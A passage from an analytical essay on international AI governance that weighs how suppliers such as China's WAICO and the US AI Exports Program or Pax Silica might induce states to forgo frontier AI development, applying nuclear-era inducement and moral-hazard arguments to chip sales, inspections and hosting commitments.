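None of WAICO's announced aims requires members to forgo frontier development. A country could join, download Chinese models and carry on with a national project. WAICO so far guarantees even less than Article IV, but it also asks less of its members, which is a problem for anyone who wants states to give up frontier development in return for access.

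Specialists disagree about how attractive the offer will be. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of short commentaries, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes WAICO as a way of moving developing countries onto Chinese technology. She thinks the offer is more appealing than China's earlier attempts at technology governance but wants to see a broader range of members. Johanna Costigan doubts that China would put its promises of equality ahead of its political preferences, so p is below 1 for Chinese promises too. She points to Taiwan, which is building its own language model to depend less on Chinese ones.

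The supply of open models may not last either. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes media reports that China may restrict access to its open models, but she can't tell whether the motive would be safety or fear of losing know-how. Schaefer says companies might also choose to stop releasing weights, because training is getting more expensive and they need the revenue from closed models, and because more powerful models are riskier to publish. But President Xi Jinping repeated China's commitment to open-source AI in July, and Schaefer expects stricter testing and release rules before any broad move away from open models.

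If China did stop, the fall in O would be limited at first. Countries would keep the weights they had already downloaded, and on Raschka's figures the best American open model was only about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. O would fall more later, as the old weights became outdated, but only if American companies also stopped publishing theirs.

### America's own offers

The United States, the most likely supplier in most proposals, is already offering advanced AI under an executive order that does not require buyers to give up frontier development. The order, issued in July 2025, created the American AI Exports Program, in which groups of companies propose packages of chips, data centre equipment, models and applications for foreign customers, and the government can help with finance. One of the order's stated aims is to reduce the world's dependence on AI from America's adversaries.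 The sales must comply with American export controls.

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 as a partnership covering the supply chain from minerals to chips and data centres. Japan, South Korea and Britain were among the first signatories, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026. Members declare that they will protect sensitive technology and reduce their dependence on suppliers that might exploit that dependence, but they make no promise about what models they will train.

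The Gulf states have obtained the hardware itself. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. MITSMR Middle East later reported that Washington had relaxed its chip curbs on the Emirates after their support in the Iran conflict. As in the Saudi nuclear agreement, political support seems to have counted for more than any limit on what the buyer may build.

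These sales raise q as well as O. Even at the speed of Nvidia's older B200, 35,000 chips could do 10²⁶ FLOP of training in about five weeks, if the owner had the people and data to use them. A Gulf government that can buy such chips in return for security controls and political support has little reason to accept a stricter bargain. To make giving up frontier development attractive, Washington would have to withhold something it now sells and get other suppliers to do the same.

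### Paying states to give up a pretence

A supplier that offers more to states with national AI projects gives other states a reason to start one. The nuclear strategist Tristan Volpe considered this problem when the United States was trying to persuade its allies to forgo enrichment and reprocessing. *Atomic Inducements* (Volpe 2017) argues that these allies could turn to other suppliers, and that sanctioning them would also hurt the United States. It therefore recommends "buying out" their plans with packages of political, economic and military help.

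Volpe argues that an offer is likely to succeed only before a country has built much, because an established programme is harder to trade away. Volpe expected inducements to fail with Japan and South Korea, which had mature nuclear industries, but saw promise in Saudi Arabia and Jordan. Nine years later, Saudi Arabia has its agreement with Washington without having renounced enrichment. This doesn't refute Volpe, since the terms a state accepts depend on what it is offered, but it does show that a state with no reactor can gain by refusing to give up the option to enrich.

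Volpe warns of moral hazard, which here means that the prospect of a reward encourages the behaviour the supplier wants to stop. Suppose a supplier adds benefits worth 15 for any state that cancels a frontier project. A state with no real chance of building frontier AI could announce a project, hire a few well-known researchers and rent some chips, at a cost of 5. It would then cancel the project and come out 10 ahead. The supplier can prevent this only if a convincing pretence costs more than the reward is worth.

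Early offers make the problem worse, because a serious project and a pretend one look much the same before either has built anything. The supplier could tell them apart more easily if it waited for evidence, but by then a state with a serious project would want more in return for giving it up.

AI does have the advantage that large numbers of chips are hard to hide. Bogaart and colleagues describe a public database that tracks which countries AI chips end up in. A supplier could judge a state by its hardware, engineers and trained models rather than by its speeches about national AI. But that would encourage a state that was only pretending to pursue frontier AI to buy real chips, and it might end up with a project it no longer wanted to cancel.

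Offering the same access to every state that signs, as Article IV does on paper, removes the reward for pretending to have frontier ambitions. It is expensive, since most of the money goes to countries that were never going to build a frontier model, and it still might not persuade the few that could to forgo one. A compromise would set the basic package by population and income, and negotiate separately with the handful of countries whose hardware makes their ambitions believable.

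### What else can a state trade?

The states that could most easily be persuaded to sign are those that can't build a frontier model, but they may be able to help or hinder others who can. They can let inspectors into their data centres, stop traders from re-exporting restricted chips, and refuse to host foreign projects that other countries would forbid. These promises require the recipient to give something up and are useful to the supplier, so they make a better basis for a bargain than a promise not to build a model the recipient couldn't build anyway.

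The value of a state's commitments depends on its location and resources. A country whose ports handle many chips can do a lot to stop smuggling. A country with cheap electricity and plenty of money could host a frontier project, and would lose income by turning one away. The Emirates would want a lot in return for refusing, because they have chosen to make hosting data centres their business. Most poor countries don't have several gigawatts of spare power, so the largest projects would not go there anyway. They could still host smaller projects, which will matter more if the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling.

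Refusal to host a forbidden project also works only if nearly every country that could host one refuses. If nineteen of twenty such countries refuse, the developers can still go to the twentieth. The supplier might offer the early signatories very little and then face a high demand from the last one, which has a strong incentive to hold out. The supplier could avoid some of this problem by limiting the benefits to members and denying chips to countries that stay outside, as several published proposals would.

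The recipient can also withdraw these concessions if its supplier stops delivering. A state with no prospect of frontier AI cannot credibly threaten to rejoin the race, but it can expel inspectors or open its data centres to the supplier's rivals. That gives it some of the leverage that Stafford and Trager's laggard gets from its research, and gives the supplier a reason to keep its promise. The supplier would prefer concessions that are hard to reverse, such as hardware limits in the chips, but the recipient should be slow to grant those before it has received much access.

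Some countries have no chip trade, little spare electricity and no data centres to inspect. They can offer their signature and their support in international bodies. Suppliers may want both, since a limit that nearly every state has accepted is easier to enforce against the few that haven't. But suppliers are unlikely to give much computing time in return.
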